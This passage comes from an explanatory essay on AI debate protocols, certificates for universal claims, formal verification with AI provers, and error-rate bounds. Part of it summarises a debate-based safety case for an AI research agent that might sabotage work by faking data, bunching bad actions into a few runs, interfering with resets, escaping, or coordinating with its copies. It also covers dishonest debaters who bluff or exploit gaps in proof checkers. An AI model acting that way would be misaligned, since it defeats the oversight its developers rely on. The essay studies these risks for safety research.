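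Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that stability affects the protocol's usefulness but not its safety. A dishonest prover gains nothing from a fragile argument, because soundness doesn't depend on stability. They also think it reasonable to distrust fragile arguments that rest on human judgement. Researchers who combine many studies, for example, often check whether leaving out any one would change the conclusion. For exact subclaims, such as steps in a mathematical proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the debaters could supply machine-checked proofs instead.

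Voting can make some arguments more stable. If three independent pieces of evidence are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 97 per cent of the time. But if all three come from the same flawed dataset, the majority is right only 90 per cent of the time. The protocol doesn't check whether evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that if debaters rely on voting for stability, safety also requires independence.

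It is also unclear how many questions have independent evidence. In the comments on the post, Jacob Pfau proposes testing debaters on whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau doesn't know what independent evidence would look like in this case.

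### Finding a good estimator

The soundness proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to build one. The proof's procedure starts with an estimator that gives every combination of answers the same probability. If the prover can distinguish these estimates from the truth, the procedure adjusts them to remove that advantage, and repeats this until the advantage is negligible. Each adjustment compares the estimates with the true answers, which nobody can feasibly compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that this procedure cannot be run, so training has to find the estimator in some other way.

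The finished estimator can be fairly small because the number of adjustments is limited. The proof gives a maximum of 9 × 2^q/δ² per round, where δ is the advantage the prover may keep. With ten subclaims, three rounds and the margins behind the 5 per cent result above, the maximum is about 4.5 billion adjustments for ρ = 1 and 4.5 × 10¹⁷ for ρ = 10. A trained model might need far fewer, but for a universal claim over 1,000 cases, these limits give no reason to prefer an estimator to checking every case.

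Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train the protocol with language models in *When Debate Fails*. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters debated reading-comprehension questions about passages of several thousand words, and larger models stood in for the person who judges the last subclaim. The estimator learned directly from labels showing which subclaims were true, so it had more help than it would get on questions nobody can answer.

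Even so, its estimates didn't reliably improve. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and its prover behaved almost as it had before training. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter models, the estimator gave probabilities near 50 per cent at every level, and the prover's subclaims drifted from the claims they were meant to support.

Guan and Hou say that this doesn't refute the protocol, but they attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way language models learn, rather than to the size of the models. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The models were very small by current standards, the debates were shallow, and the judges' verdicts were noisy. The experiment also didn't include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so it provides little evidence about the problem the protocol was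 meant to address.

### Whether obfuscation is still a problem

Barnes was impressed by the theory but thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She had always seen the difficulty as one of completeness, because a judge can ignore every argument that might be obfuscated and so avoid being fooled. The estimator's protocol is more refined because it can reward a long proof whose prover knows every step, but Barnes doesn't think it solves the examples in her original post with Christiano.

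Pfau asked why the result shouldn't be considered more important, since it shows that a dishonest prover can no longer win by hiding a flaw from both sides. One possible reason he raised is that the proof shows only that small estimators exist, which may be too weak to matter in practice.

Barnes sees two ways debate could still work. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because an honest debater can usually find a short and stable argument. She suspects that people in her experiments could have made more use of independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, a better protocol might detect when the debaters understand an argument well enough to know which branch would contain any flaw. Debaters understand the primality test this well because they have mathematical concepts that let them judge each lemma quickly.

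Another commenter asked what happens if the prover can locate the flaw and the estimator can't. Geoffrey Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would, and that the guarantee fails if the prover is a stronger or very different model.

The person who judges the last subclaim can also be predictably wrong. Charlie Steiner gave the example of people who consistently rate cheerful claims as probable and gloomy ones as improbable. A prover could word its subclaims so that these judgements contradict one another. The estimator would then lose whether it predicted the person's answers or kept its own estimates consistent. Irving agreed that this is a big issue, because biased judgements can lead to a wrong answer even if people check every branch of an argument, and debate is only a faster way of doing that check. He thought it might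 still be possible to find protocols that withstand some kinds of systematic error.

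## Turning a universal claim into a proof that can be checked

A guest list has a million names in alphabetical order, and A claims that "Marple" is not one of them. A can prove this by showing the judge two entries instead of all million. If entry 514,208 is "Marlow" and entry 514,209 is "Marsh", then "Marple" isn't on the list, because it would have to come between them.

A has turned a claim of absence into a claim of presence. It no longer defends "no entry is Marple" but "two neighbouring entries have Marple's place between them", and it can show those entries. In general, A replaces ∀w not R(x, w) with

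∃π V(x, π) = 1

where π is a certificate and V is a fast check that never accepts if a witness exists.

The two names prove that a name is absent only if the list is sorted, which is itself a universal claim. But that claim covers only 999,999 pairs of neighbours, so a bounded B can check them all and refute the claim if it finds one pair in the wrong order. Once somebody has confirmed that the list is sorted, two neighbouring entries are enough to prove that any other name is absent from it.

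### A certificate that 97 is prime

A number above 1 is prime if no smaller number above 1 divides it. In 1975 Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a short certificate for this claim of absence. For 97, the certificate is the number 5 together with the factorisation 96 = 2⁵ × 3. The judge works out three remainders on division by 97:

- 5⁹⁶ leaves 1.
- 5⁴⁸ leaves 96.
- 5³² leaves 35.

The exponents are 96, 48 and 32, which are 96 itself and 96 divided by each of its prime factors, 2 and 3. Repeated squaring keeps the work small. 5² is 25, and dividing by 97 leaves a remainder of 43 for 5⁴, 6 for 5⁸, 36 for 5¹⁶ and 35 for 5³². Since 5⁴⁸ is 5³² × 5¹⁶, it leaves the same remainder as 35 × 36, namely 96. Squaring again, 5⁹⁶ leaves the same remainder as 96², namely 1.

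These remainders rule out every divisor of 97:

1. Let k be the smallest exponent for which 5ᵏ leaves 1. The remainders of the powers of 5 repeat every k steps, so k divides 96.
2. If k were smaller than 96, it would divide 48 or 32, and 5⁴⁸ or 5³² would leave 1. Neither does, so k is 96.
3. The 96 powers from 5¹ to 5⁹⁶ therefore all leave different remainders. None leaves 0, because every later power would then leave 0 too. So the remainders are the numbers from 1 to 96 in some order.
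4. Take any number d from 2 to 96. It is the remainder of some power 5ʲ, so d × 5⁹⁶⁻ʲ leaves 1. In other words, a multiple of d is one more than a multiple of 97. If d divided 97, it would divide both of these consecutive numbers, and only 1 can do that.

The judge needs to check more than the first remainder. For example, 3⁹⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 91, even though 91 is 7 × 13. The judge rejects the certificate because 3³⁰ also leaves a remainder of 1, and 30 is 90 divided by its prime factor 3. A dishonest A would fail with every other base too.

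The prime factors of n − 1 may need certificates of their own. For example, 388 = 2² × 97, and base 2 works for 389 because dividing 2³⁸⁸, 2¹⁹⁴ and 2⁴ by 389 leaves remainders of 1, 388 and 16. The judge must also check that 97 is prime, so the certificate for 389 includes one for 97. Even so, the certificate for a prime of b binary digits is only about b² bits long. For a prime of 1,024 binary digits, that is about 130 kilobytes, whereas trying every divisor up to its square root would take about 10¹⁵⁴ divisions.

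To produce the certificate, A has to factor n − 1, which may be infeasible for a large prime. A can instead use the polynomial-time primality test that Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found in 2002. A run of the test certifies whether n is prime or composite.

### Assigning tasks to people

A manager wants to assign twenty tasks to twenty people, one task each, but not everybody can do every task. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to pair them up, and A claims that none works. If three of the tasks are welding, diving and blasting, and only two people can do any of them, A can prove its claim by naming those three tasks.

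Anyone can see that two people can't take three tasks, so a certificate of this kind never misleads the judge. Hall's theorem, which Philip Hall published in 1935, guarantees that such a certificate exists whenever no full assignment is possible, because some group of tasks is then larger than the group of people who can do them.

A bounded debater can also find the group. Suppose the manager has filled some tasks and the next one is welding. A lists everyone who can weld. If they are all busy, A adds the tasks they are doing now, then everyone who can do those tasks, and so on. If the list reaches someone who is free, a chain of swaps frees a welder. If the list stops growing first, each person on it is assigned one of the listed tasks, and no one is assigned to welding. Welding and the other listed tasks then outnumber the people who can do them by one, so these tasks are the certificate.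 Each search checks no more than 400 pairs of task and person, and twenty searches are enough.

There is always either a full assignment or a group of tasks with too few people, never both, so denying that one exists is the same as claiming that the other does. Mathematicians call this kind of relationship a duality.

### Questions with certificates for both answers

The table compares some questions in both NP and coNP, which have a short certificate for each answer, with satisfiability.

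| Question | Certificate for "yes" | Certificate for "no" | Can a bounded debater always find the certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the name on this sorted list? | its position | two neighbouring entries | yes |
| Can every task get its own qualified person? | an assignment | a group of tasks with too few people | yes |
| Is this number prime? | a run of the 2002 test | a run of the 2002 test | yes |
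| Does this number have a factor between 2 and k? | the factor | all its prime factors | no method known |
| Is this formula satisfiable? | a choice of values | none known that is always short | no method known |

If the honest debater can always find its certificate, the judge never has to decide what a missing certificate means, and the honest debater wins whichever side has the burden of proof. The row about factors shows that the honest debater may be unable to find its certificate even when both answers have short ones.

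A can't expect such a certificate for every program that never crashes. A question is NP-complete if it is in NP and fast procedures can translate every other question in NP into it. Satisfiability is NP-complete, and so is the question of whether a program crashes on some input within a given number of steps. If one NP-complete question had short certificates for both answers, every question in NP would, and NP would equal coNP.

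### Why interactive proofs don't help bounded debaters

A prover can use the sum-check protocol to show that no choice of values satisfies a formula. The prover answers random questions instead of handing over a certificate.

The judge first turns the formula into algebra, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". "Not p" becomes 1 − p, "and" becomes multiplication, and "p or q" becomes p + q − pq. The formula "(p or q) and (not p or not q)" becomes

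F(p, q) = (p + q − pq)(1 − pq)

F is 1 when the values satisfy the formula and 0 when they don't, so summing F over all four choices counts the ones that satisfy it. The sum here is 2. Suppose a dishonest prover claims it is 0.

1. The judge asks for F(p, 0) + F(p, 1) as a polynomial in p. The true answer is p + (1 − p), which is always 1. But this gives a total of 2 when the judge adds its values at p = 0 and p = 1, so the prover has to send something false, such as 1 − 2p.
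2. The judge picks a random value for p, say 3. The prover's polynomial gives −5, while the correct value is 1, so the prover now has to defend a false claim about F(3, 0) + F(3, 1).
3. The prover sends a polynomial in q that it says is F(3, q). To match −5, this has to be false too.
4. The judge picks a random value for q, works out F(3, q) from the formula and compares.

Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two values. If the judge picks each number from a million options, the prover escapes detection with probability at most 4 in a million.

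A hundred variables take a hundred rounds, which is still little work for the judge, but the honest prover's first message is a sum of 2⁹⁹ terms, or about 6 × 10²⁹. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the prover knows that the total is 0, but it can't work out from that the sum at p = 3, where F can take values other than 0 and 1. A prover that could compute these sums for every formula could also count satisfying choices, which is at least as hard as finding one. Bounded debaters can't do this, although provers with unlimited computation can.

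The judge also needs a formula to evaluate at p = 3. Human judgement doesn't come as a formula, so the theorem IP = PSPACE fails for questions that depend on human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the PCP theorem, which lets a prover encode a certificate so that the judge can test it by reading three randomly chosen bits, fails for these questions too.

Bounded provers can still use interactive proofs for computations they can run. Brown-Cohen and colleagues took their idea of double efficiency from earlier protocols in which a prover runs a polynomial-time computation and convinces a judge who spends far less time. A judge could use such a protocol to check the search for a group of understaffed tasks in a very large firm, but not a search through 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, because a bounded prover couldn't run it.

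### The seL4 kernel

In formal verification, people state a claim about a program in a logical language and write a proof that another program checks step by step. One of the largest examples is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor). Its proof establishes the universal claim that, whatever the programs running on the kernel do, its C code does only what its specification allows, which means among other things that it never crashes.

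The proof covers an unlimited number of situations with a finite number of cases. For example, it shows that a condition holds when the kernel starts and that each kernel operation preserves it, so the condition holds after any sequence of operations. The proof also shows that a more detailed specification allows only behavior that the abstract one allows, and that the C code does only what the detailed specification allows.

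According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covers 7,500 of them. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of C. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including design and new tools. Gernot Heiser (2009), one of its leaders, attributed 12 of these to verifying the kernel and 10 to building the formal frameworks. The first C version had taken two weeks to write. Heiser estimated that a second verification of this kind would take 6 person-years, compared with 4 to 6 for developing such a kernel by conventional methods.

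Heiser also reported that testing had found 16 bugs, while verification found 160 in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification. If all 16 were in the C code, testing had found about one in eleven of the bugs there.

### Proofs written by AI systems

AI systems could take over much of this work, and the judge wouldn't have to trust them, because the proof checker checks every step. So far, their results vary a lot by task.

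In mathematics, a common test is miniF2F, a set of competition-style problems. *AI is rewriting the world's software. Who checks the math?* gives DeepSeek-Prover-V2's success rate on it as 88.9 per cent. For software, *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested whether language models could write a program from a formal specification, together with a proof that the program meets it. The tasks used three languages: Dafny, in which an automatic solver does much of the proving; Verus, which checks Rust programs; and Lean, which people use for both mathematics and software.

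Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a fairly small model (7 billion parameters) on steps from the seL4 proof. They tested it on theorems kept out of its training data and on three other security-related projects.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Competition-style mathematics | 88.9% |
| Program and proof in Dafny | 82.2% |
| Program and proof in Verus | 44.2% |
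| Program and proof in Lean | 26.8% |
| 660 theorems from seL4 | 51.7% |
| 451 theorems from other security-related projects | 53.9% |

*A benchmark for vericoding* suggests two reasons for the differences between languages: Verus makes the model deal with machine-level details such as integer overflow, and models had seen Lean mainly in mathematics. On Lean tasks based on the NumPy numerical library, the models together solved only 7.6 per cent. The best performers were Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, both from August 2025, so current models may do considerably better.

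The seL4 result also has caveats. The best earlier figure, 27.1 per cent, was for GPT-4 on a different selection of 340 theorems. Zhang and colleagues also gave their model the relevant definitions and earlier lemmas. People had already divided the claim about the kernel into thousands of provable statements, and the model only had to prove some of them. Finding the right statements may be harder. Even the proofs can be too hard for much larger models. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), two reasoning models failed to prove a typical seL4 theorem, even after the researchers gave them several rounds of the checker's error messages, though this was only one theorem.

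People had already proved all 660 seL4 theorems, so all of them are true. If this model had been A in a debate under the rule "prove absence or lose", the judge would have wrongly rejected 319 of them. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs, not just tests* describes evaluations that also accept a proof of the negation, which is a concrete counterexample. In a debate, A could try to prove that the program meets its specification while B tried to prove that it doesn't. If both failed, the judge could leave the question open.

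Some developers report that verification is already fast enough to be useful. In a presentation by Lean (2026), Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt, says, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." A tool translates the engineers' Rust code into Lean, so they don't have to write a special version for the proof.

### What a proof leaves unproved

A formal proof can't show that the specification matches what people meant. In the code review, A could satisfy "the function crashes on no input" with a function that always returns 0. Similarly, a sorting program that always returns an empty list satisfies "the output is in ascending order". To exclude that program, the specification must also require the output to contain the same entries as the input. The 150 or so mistakes in the seL4 specification suggest that experts get specifications wrong too.

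In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives the example of an AI system that rewrites an encryption library used to protect internet traffic. The new code passes every test, but one of its branches depends on the secret key, so an attacker may be able to learn about the key by timing the program. De Moura points out that a proof covers every possible input. But a proof about the program's outputs alone would not exclude this flaw, because the specification would have to forbid branches that depend on the key.

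A proof also relies on software and hardware that it doesn't verify. The seL4 proof assumes that the compiler and processor work correctly, and it doesn't cover 1,200 lines of assembly and boot code. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes tested a verified version of the compression library zlib on many generated inputs and found a memory error. The error was in Lean's runtime, the code that supports Lean programs while they run, which the proof didn't cover.

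A dishonest debater has a reason to look for such gaps. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns that proof assistants can't be relied on against someone trying to cheat, though a reader's comment on it mentions a newer Lean checker meant to address this. A debater could also simply leave out the difficult part of a proof. Isabelle, the system behind the seL4 proof, lets users write "sorry" where a proof should go, so Zhang and colleagues counted only proofs without such placeholders.

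B can attack a specification by showing one behaviour that it allows and the user wouldn't want, such as returning the empty list. The claim that no such behaviour exists is also universal, but checking this one takes human judgement. It may still be easier to debate than the original claim if the specification is much shorter than the program.

How much people have to read depends on the task. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote both the specifications and the proofs for three existing codebases. The agents produced more than 1,200 checked theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot, but somebody still has to decide whether the theorems state the right properties. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* avoids much of this work because it translates a textbook from one proof language into another. Every translation has to mean the same as the original, so people could define correctness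 once for all of them. The company says AI translated all 1,276 statements with about two person-days of human effort.

### Short certificates for surprising claims

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s rather than the expected 10, for example, he would think there was an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to explain the behaviour of neural networks, turned this idea into a conjecture about certificates in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

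The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The property P(C) holds if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. This is a universal claim, and a single input would refute it. The conjecture is that a polynomial-time checker V exists that takes C and a string π and meets two conditions:

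- For every C with property P, there is a π, of length polynomial in the size of C, such that V(C, π) = 1.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

When n is 20, about 1.1 trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle of all possible inputs, each of these would have about a one in a million chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros. We would then expect about a million of them to do so, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰. The Center's definition of a random circuit allows fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits of this size, so we wouldn't expect chance to produce even one with property P.

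But such circuits do exist. One example flips every bit, so an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. That short description explains why the property holds. According to the conjecture, every circuit with the property has some structure that can be described to V in a short string.

The Alignment Research Center had to discard simpler versions. In one, the surprising property was that a circuit with a single output bit always outputs 1, which V could have tested on a few random inputs without any certificate. Sampling doesn't settle the current version, because when n is 100, a random input ending in 100 zeros has only about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of being a counterexample.

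If V had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, and not just 99 per cent of random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. For any ordinary circuit D with n input bits and one output bit, we can build a reversible circuit on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z, that flips every bit of z when D(x) = 0 and otherwise changes nothing. If z starts as all zeros, it stays that way exactly when D(x) = 1, so the reversible circuit has property P if and only if D never outputs 1. The Center's footnote states this last step backwards, but the argument works.

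V's certificates are weaker than proofs because V may accept some circuits that lack property P. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest without any visible pattern. By the same kind of estimate, about 37 per cent of such circuits have property P. V must accept those, and it may be unable to distinguish them from the other 63 per cent.

This weakness matters in a debate if the dishonest debater can choose the circuit, because the 99 per cent applies only to random circuits and the debater could pick one that V wrongly accepts.

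One of the Center's researchers says that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. Some readers objected that many mathematical facts have no explanation beyond somebody having checked them. Jacob Hilton, also at the Center, replied that the principle doesn't apply to ordinary coincidences, and that only far rarer ones need a reason. For example, if it takes 10 bits to single out one possibility, there are 1,024 possibilities, and a property with a 1 per cent chance should hold for about ten of them.

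*Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, under an additional assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions that replace 99 per cent with a figure as close to 100 per cent as desired. The checker's running time may grow very quickly in the process, so this doesn't prove that NP equals coNP. The post's author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false, but notes that refuting it would prove that NP differs from coNP, and therefore that P differs from NP. Proving the conjecture may be no easier. The Center suspects that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle it, though researchers might still find a checker that seems to work.

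*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes a version of the conjecture for neural networks with random weights. It uses an approximation for wide networks to show that the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent if the function applied at each neuron is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The surprising property in this version is that no input in a given set makes all the outputs negative. The paper doesn't prove that short certificates exist for this property. If the conjecture is false, Dunbar and Aaronson would expect circuits that nobody can explain to be common, including inside AI models.

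## Weaker claims that sampling and search tests can support

A debater that can't prove that a program never crashes may still defend a weaker claim. It could say that the program crashes on fewer than one input in 1,000, that it never crashes on the inputs its users will enter, or that a tester who finds most bugs found none in it. The judge can check these claims with much less work, but they can all be true of a program that crashes on some input.

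### A failure rate instead of "none"

Suppose the judge runs the program on n inputs drawn at random and it passes every time. If the program fails on a share r of all inputs, each test passes with probability 1 − r, so all n pass with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The judge can ask how large r would have to be for this result to have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

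When r is small, ln(1 − r) is very close to −r, so r ≈ 3/n. With n = 3,000, r is about one in 1,000. If the program failed more often than this, 3,000 random tests would have exposed a failure at least 95 per cent of the time. The judge can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

Doctors use the same rule. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because some surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hospital that moves low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks to beds without heart monitors. None of the first 100 patients comes to harm, but by the 3/n rule the risk could still be as high as 3 per cent.

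The bound does not account for what the judge already knew. If similar programs have failed about once in a million runs, 3,000 passes give no reason to think that this one fails once in 1,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious figures can lead to bad decisions later. For example, a team might compare this program with an older one that failed 2 of 10,000 tests. The 95 per cent bound is about 0.06 per cent for the older program and 0.1 per cent for the new one, so a team that looked only at the bounds would choose the older program, even though it has failed tests and the new one has not.

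Lower rates need more tests. To support a rate below one in a million, the judge needs 3 million passes, which takes 50 minutes at 1,000 tests per second. If a person spends a minute judging each result, the same tests take about 25 working years. The judge also has to draw the inputs after A has committed to the program, since A could otherwise pick 3,000 inputs that it knows will pass.

A claim that a function rarely crashes is much weaker than a claim that it never does. The original division function from the code review crashes on one pair of numbers out of 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A could truthfully claim that it crashes on fewer than one pair in 1,000, and B could no longer win by showing the judge the crashing pair. Random testing would almost certainly miss the problem too, because a test of 3,000 random pairs would include that pair only about once in 6 quadrillion attempts. This may not matter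 if the function's inputs are random, but an attacker who knows the pair can crash the program every time.

### When one counterexample implies many

Some universal claims can't be false for just one input. Suppose A claims that (x + y)² equals x² + y² for all values of x and y. The two sides differ by 2xy, which is zero only if x or y is zero. If the judge picks x and y at random from the whole numbers 0 to 99, only 199 of the 10,000 possible pairs satisfy the equation. The chance that three random pairs all satisfy it is about 8 in a million.

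The Schwartz–Zippel lemma generalises this. Let P be a polynomial that is not zero everywhere, such as the difference between two unequal expressions. Its degree d is the largest sum of exponents in any term, so 2xy has degree 2. If the judge picks each variable at random from a set S of |S| numbers, then

Pr[P = 0] ≤ d/|S|

In the example, the bound is 2/100, just above the true figure of 1.99 per cent.

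For one variable, the lemma holds because a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. For two variables, write P in powers of x, with coefficients that depend on y. Let xⁱ be the highest power of x that appears, and let Q(y) be its coefficient, which has degree at most d − i. There are two ways for P to come out as zero:

- The random y makes Q(y) zero. This has probability at most (d − i)/|S|.
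- Q(y) is not zero, but x is a root of the polynomial that remains. That polynomial has degree i, so this has probability at most i/|S|.

The two bounds add up to d/|S|. The same argument extends the lemma to three variables, then four, and so on.

The judge can use the lemma to check that no assignment of twenty tasks to twenty people works, even if A can't name a group of tasks with too few people able to do them. The judge makes a table with a row for each task and a column for each person. Each entry is a separate variable if the person can do the task, and zero otherwise. The determinant has one term, with a plus or minus sign, for each full assignment. Every term is a different product of twenty variables, so the terms can't cancel, and the determinant is zero for all values of the variables exactly when no assignment works. The judge replaces each variable with a random number from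 one to a million and calculates the determinant. If some assignment works, the result will be zero with probability at most 20 in a million.

This kind of test depends on a low degree. The polynomial x(x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − 98) has degree 99, and among the numbers from 0 to 99 it is nonzero only at 99, so it can have a single counterexample that is hard to find by sampling, just as a program can. A program's crash condition can also be written as a polynomial with one variable for each of its 64 input bits. But the judge can run the program only with bits that are 0 or 1, so |S| = 2. If the degree is 64, the lemma's upper bound on the probability of missing a crash is 32, which is no help because every probability is at most 1.

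### Bounded error rates in a safety case

In an AI safety argument, a rate may be enough if no single mistake can do much damage. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, develop an argument of this kind. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for thinking that people can safely use a system in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by faking data. They don't try to show that the agent never does anything harmful. Instead, they argue that:

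1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in a debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training while the company uses the agent keeps its error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. In this setting, an agent with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

This argument depends heavily on the setting, in which the agent runs in an offline data centre. Developers send it a question, let it work for a fixed period such as 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and then reset the data centre. Buhl and colleagues assume that each mistake is as harmful as the agent could make it, but argue that successful sabotage would require at least Z bad actions and that the agent is unlikely to take that many in one run.

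For example, an agent that takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1 per cent takes one bad action per run on average. If the errors are independent and Z = 10, a run has about a one in nine million chance of containing enough bad actions. If Z = 1, the chance is 63 per cent. A low error rate then offers little protection, because one harmful action is enough, like the single crashing input.

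An agent that wanted to sabotage the research would have no reason to make independent errors. It could take ten bad actions in one run out of every ten and none in the rest, and its average error rate would still be 0.1 per cent. The limit therefore has to hold within each run, not just on average. Buhl and colleagues also require that separate runs can't coordinate. They acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that copies of it might coordinate without communicating because they are the same system.

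The developers can't measure this error rate by marking a random sample of answers, because people may be unable to tell which answers are right. Buhl and colleagues instead imagine a process, impractical to run, that works through every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge decide each branch. The safety case needs a proof that debate produces nearly the same answers as this process, along with reasons to think those answers are mostly true. Buhl and colleagues expect the judges' random errors to average out during training, but not their systematic ones. If people consistently accept a certain kind of bad argument, the agent could be wrong every time that kind of argument comes up.

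An error rate can also change when the questions change. Buhl and colleagues therefore want debates to evaluate the agent's answers and actions throughout its use, with regular retraining. Let m be the most that any one decision can cost, k the number of decisions between updates and T the total number of decisions. Up to a constant factor, their limit on how much worse the agent does than an aligned system is

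m × k × √T + m × ε′ × T

Per decision, the first term shrinks as T grows, while the second stays at m × ε′. With m = 1,000 dollars and ε′ = 0.1 per cent, the second term is one dollar per decision. If one decision could cause a catastrophe, m would be enormous and the limit would be of little use. Buhl and colleagues say the argument as it stands doesn't work in such high-stakes settings, and that with current techniques it isn't strong even in low-stakes ones.

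They add a stricter check for the final paper. A version of the model trained as a checker holds several debates on questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims, and the developers use the paper only if it passes them all. If each debate had an independent 50 per cent chance of catching a false claim, ten debates would all miss it about one time in 1,000. But if the checker has a blind spot, all ten may miss the same claim. They also note that a paper could mislead readers without containing any false statement.

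### Limiting the claim to certain inputs

A can also keep the word "none" and reduce the number of cases. If a program handles dates, A might claim only that it fails on none of the 73,049 dates from 1900 to 2099. The judge can test them all in just over a minute at 1,000 tests per second.

Sometimes a faulty program satisfies the narrower claim. A shop might use the original division function only to split a yearly price into between 1 and 12 monthly payments. With 12 possible divisors and about 4.3 billion possible dividends, there are about 52 billion pairs, which the judge can test in about 52 seconds at a billion runs per second. The function passes every test because it crashes only when the divisor is −1.

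The judge now needs to know that no other inputs will ever reach the function. This is another universal claim, and it may be harder to check than the first. For example, another part of the shop's software might call the function with a divisor of −1 to reverse a payment. The judge therefore needs a burden-of-proof rule for this claim too.

A should normally bear this burden, because A chose the list and benefits from leaving out difficult cases. Buhl and colleagues apply a similar rule to a developer presenting a safety case. If the developer splits a claim into parts, it must also defend a "side-claim" that the parts are enough to support the original claim, unless the parts logically imply it.

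For example, they divide the possible harm from the agent into false research papers, malicious code that leaves the data centre, and the escape of the agent itself. The case for this list is partly logical, because the agent can affect the outside world only by escaping or through what leaves the data centre, which is either a paper, as intended, or something else. The list is complete only if the data centre is isolated, and they want experts to look for other threats. They also list ways in which the imagined process that considers every argument could go wrong. Their evidence that this second list is complete would be that people had tried hard enough to find other problems.

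A can avoid much of this burden by adding a check that refuses any divisor outside the range 1 to 12. The judge then has to read only a few lines of code, and doesn't need to know which other parts of the software call the function. But the function will also refuse legitimate requests, such as a new plan with 24 monthly payments.

A limit that depends on meaning is harder to enforce. Buhl and colleagues exclude value judgements and restrict their system to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, partly because they expect people's judgements on such questions to be less biased. Developers also consult a second copy of the system, which can give advice but can't run code, and the company monitors these conversations to keep them within scope. One of this copy's tasks is to help prioritise research directions. No simple check can determine when a question about priorities becomes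 a question about values, so somebody would have to decide.

### Planting a question with a known answer

A failed search is informative if the searcher would probably have succeeded had there been something to find. An airport can test its baggage screeners by putting dummy weapons in some of the bags. If the screeners find nearly all of them, their failure to find a real weapon is good evidence that there isn't one.

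*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, June 2024) uses planted questions to test whether a debater knows what it claims to know. The debate begins with an argument whose steps rely on debater A's expertise, so the judge can't check them directly. Debater B challenges one step, and A breaks it into smaller steps that a person can judge. If the argument has 1,000 steps and each breaks into another 1,000, A writes out only 2,000 steps instead of a million. But this works only if A knows the answers to its own steps, and in an obfuscated argument A only pretends to know them.

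The earlier debate about whether 8051 is prime shows how B could expose this:

1. A claims that 8051 has no factor from 2 to 45 and none from 46 to 89. B knows that one of these claims is false, but not which.
2. B picks two primes, 89 and 101, and multiplies them to get 8989. It asks a fresh copy of A, which hasn't seen the debate, where the factors of 8989 are.
3. If the copy makes the same kind of claim about 8989, B can move the debate to that number. B knows where 89 is, so it can challenge the false claim at every split and win.
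4. If the copy says it doesn't know, B has to go back to 8051 and challenge one of the original claims.

B's number is a trapdoor question, one that is hard for everyone except whoever made it. The method works only if B can make such questions and A can't distinguish them from real ones. If B always chose two primes that were close together, for example, A might learn to recognise the planted numbers. It could then admit ignorance about those and keep bluffing about the others.

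A reader objected that A could answer "I don't know" to the planted question, and that a debater might know the secret factors in one case but not the other. Someone who made 8051 by multiplying 83 and 97 would know its factors but might not know how to factor 8989. Admitting ignorance about 8989 therefore doesn't show that a debater is bluffing about 8051.

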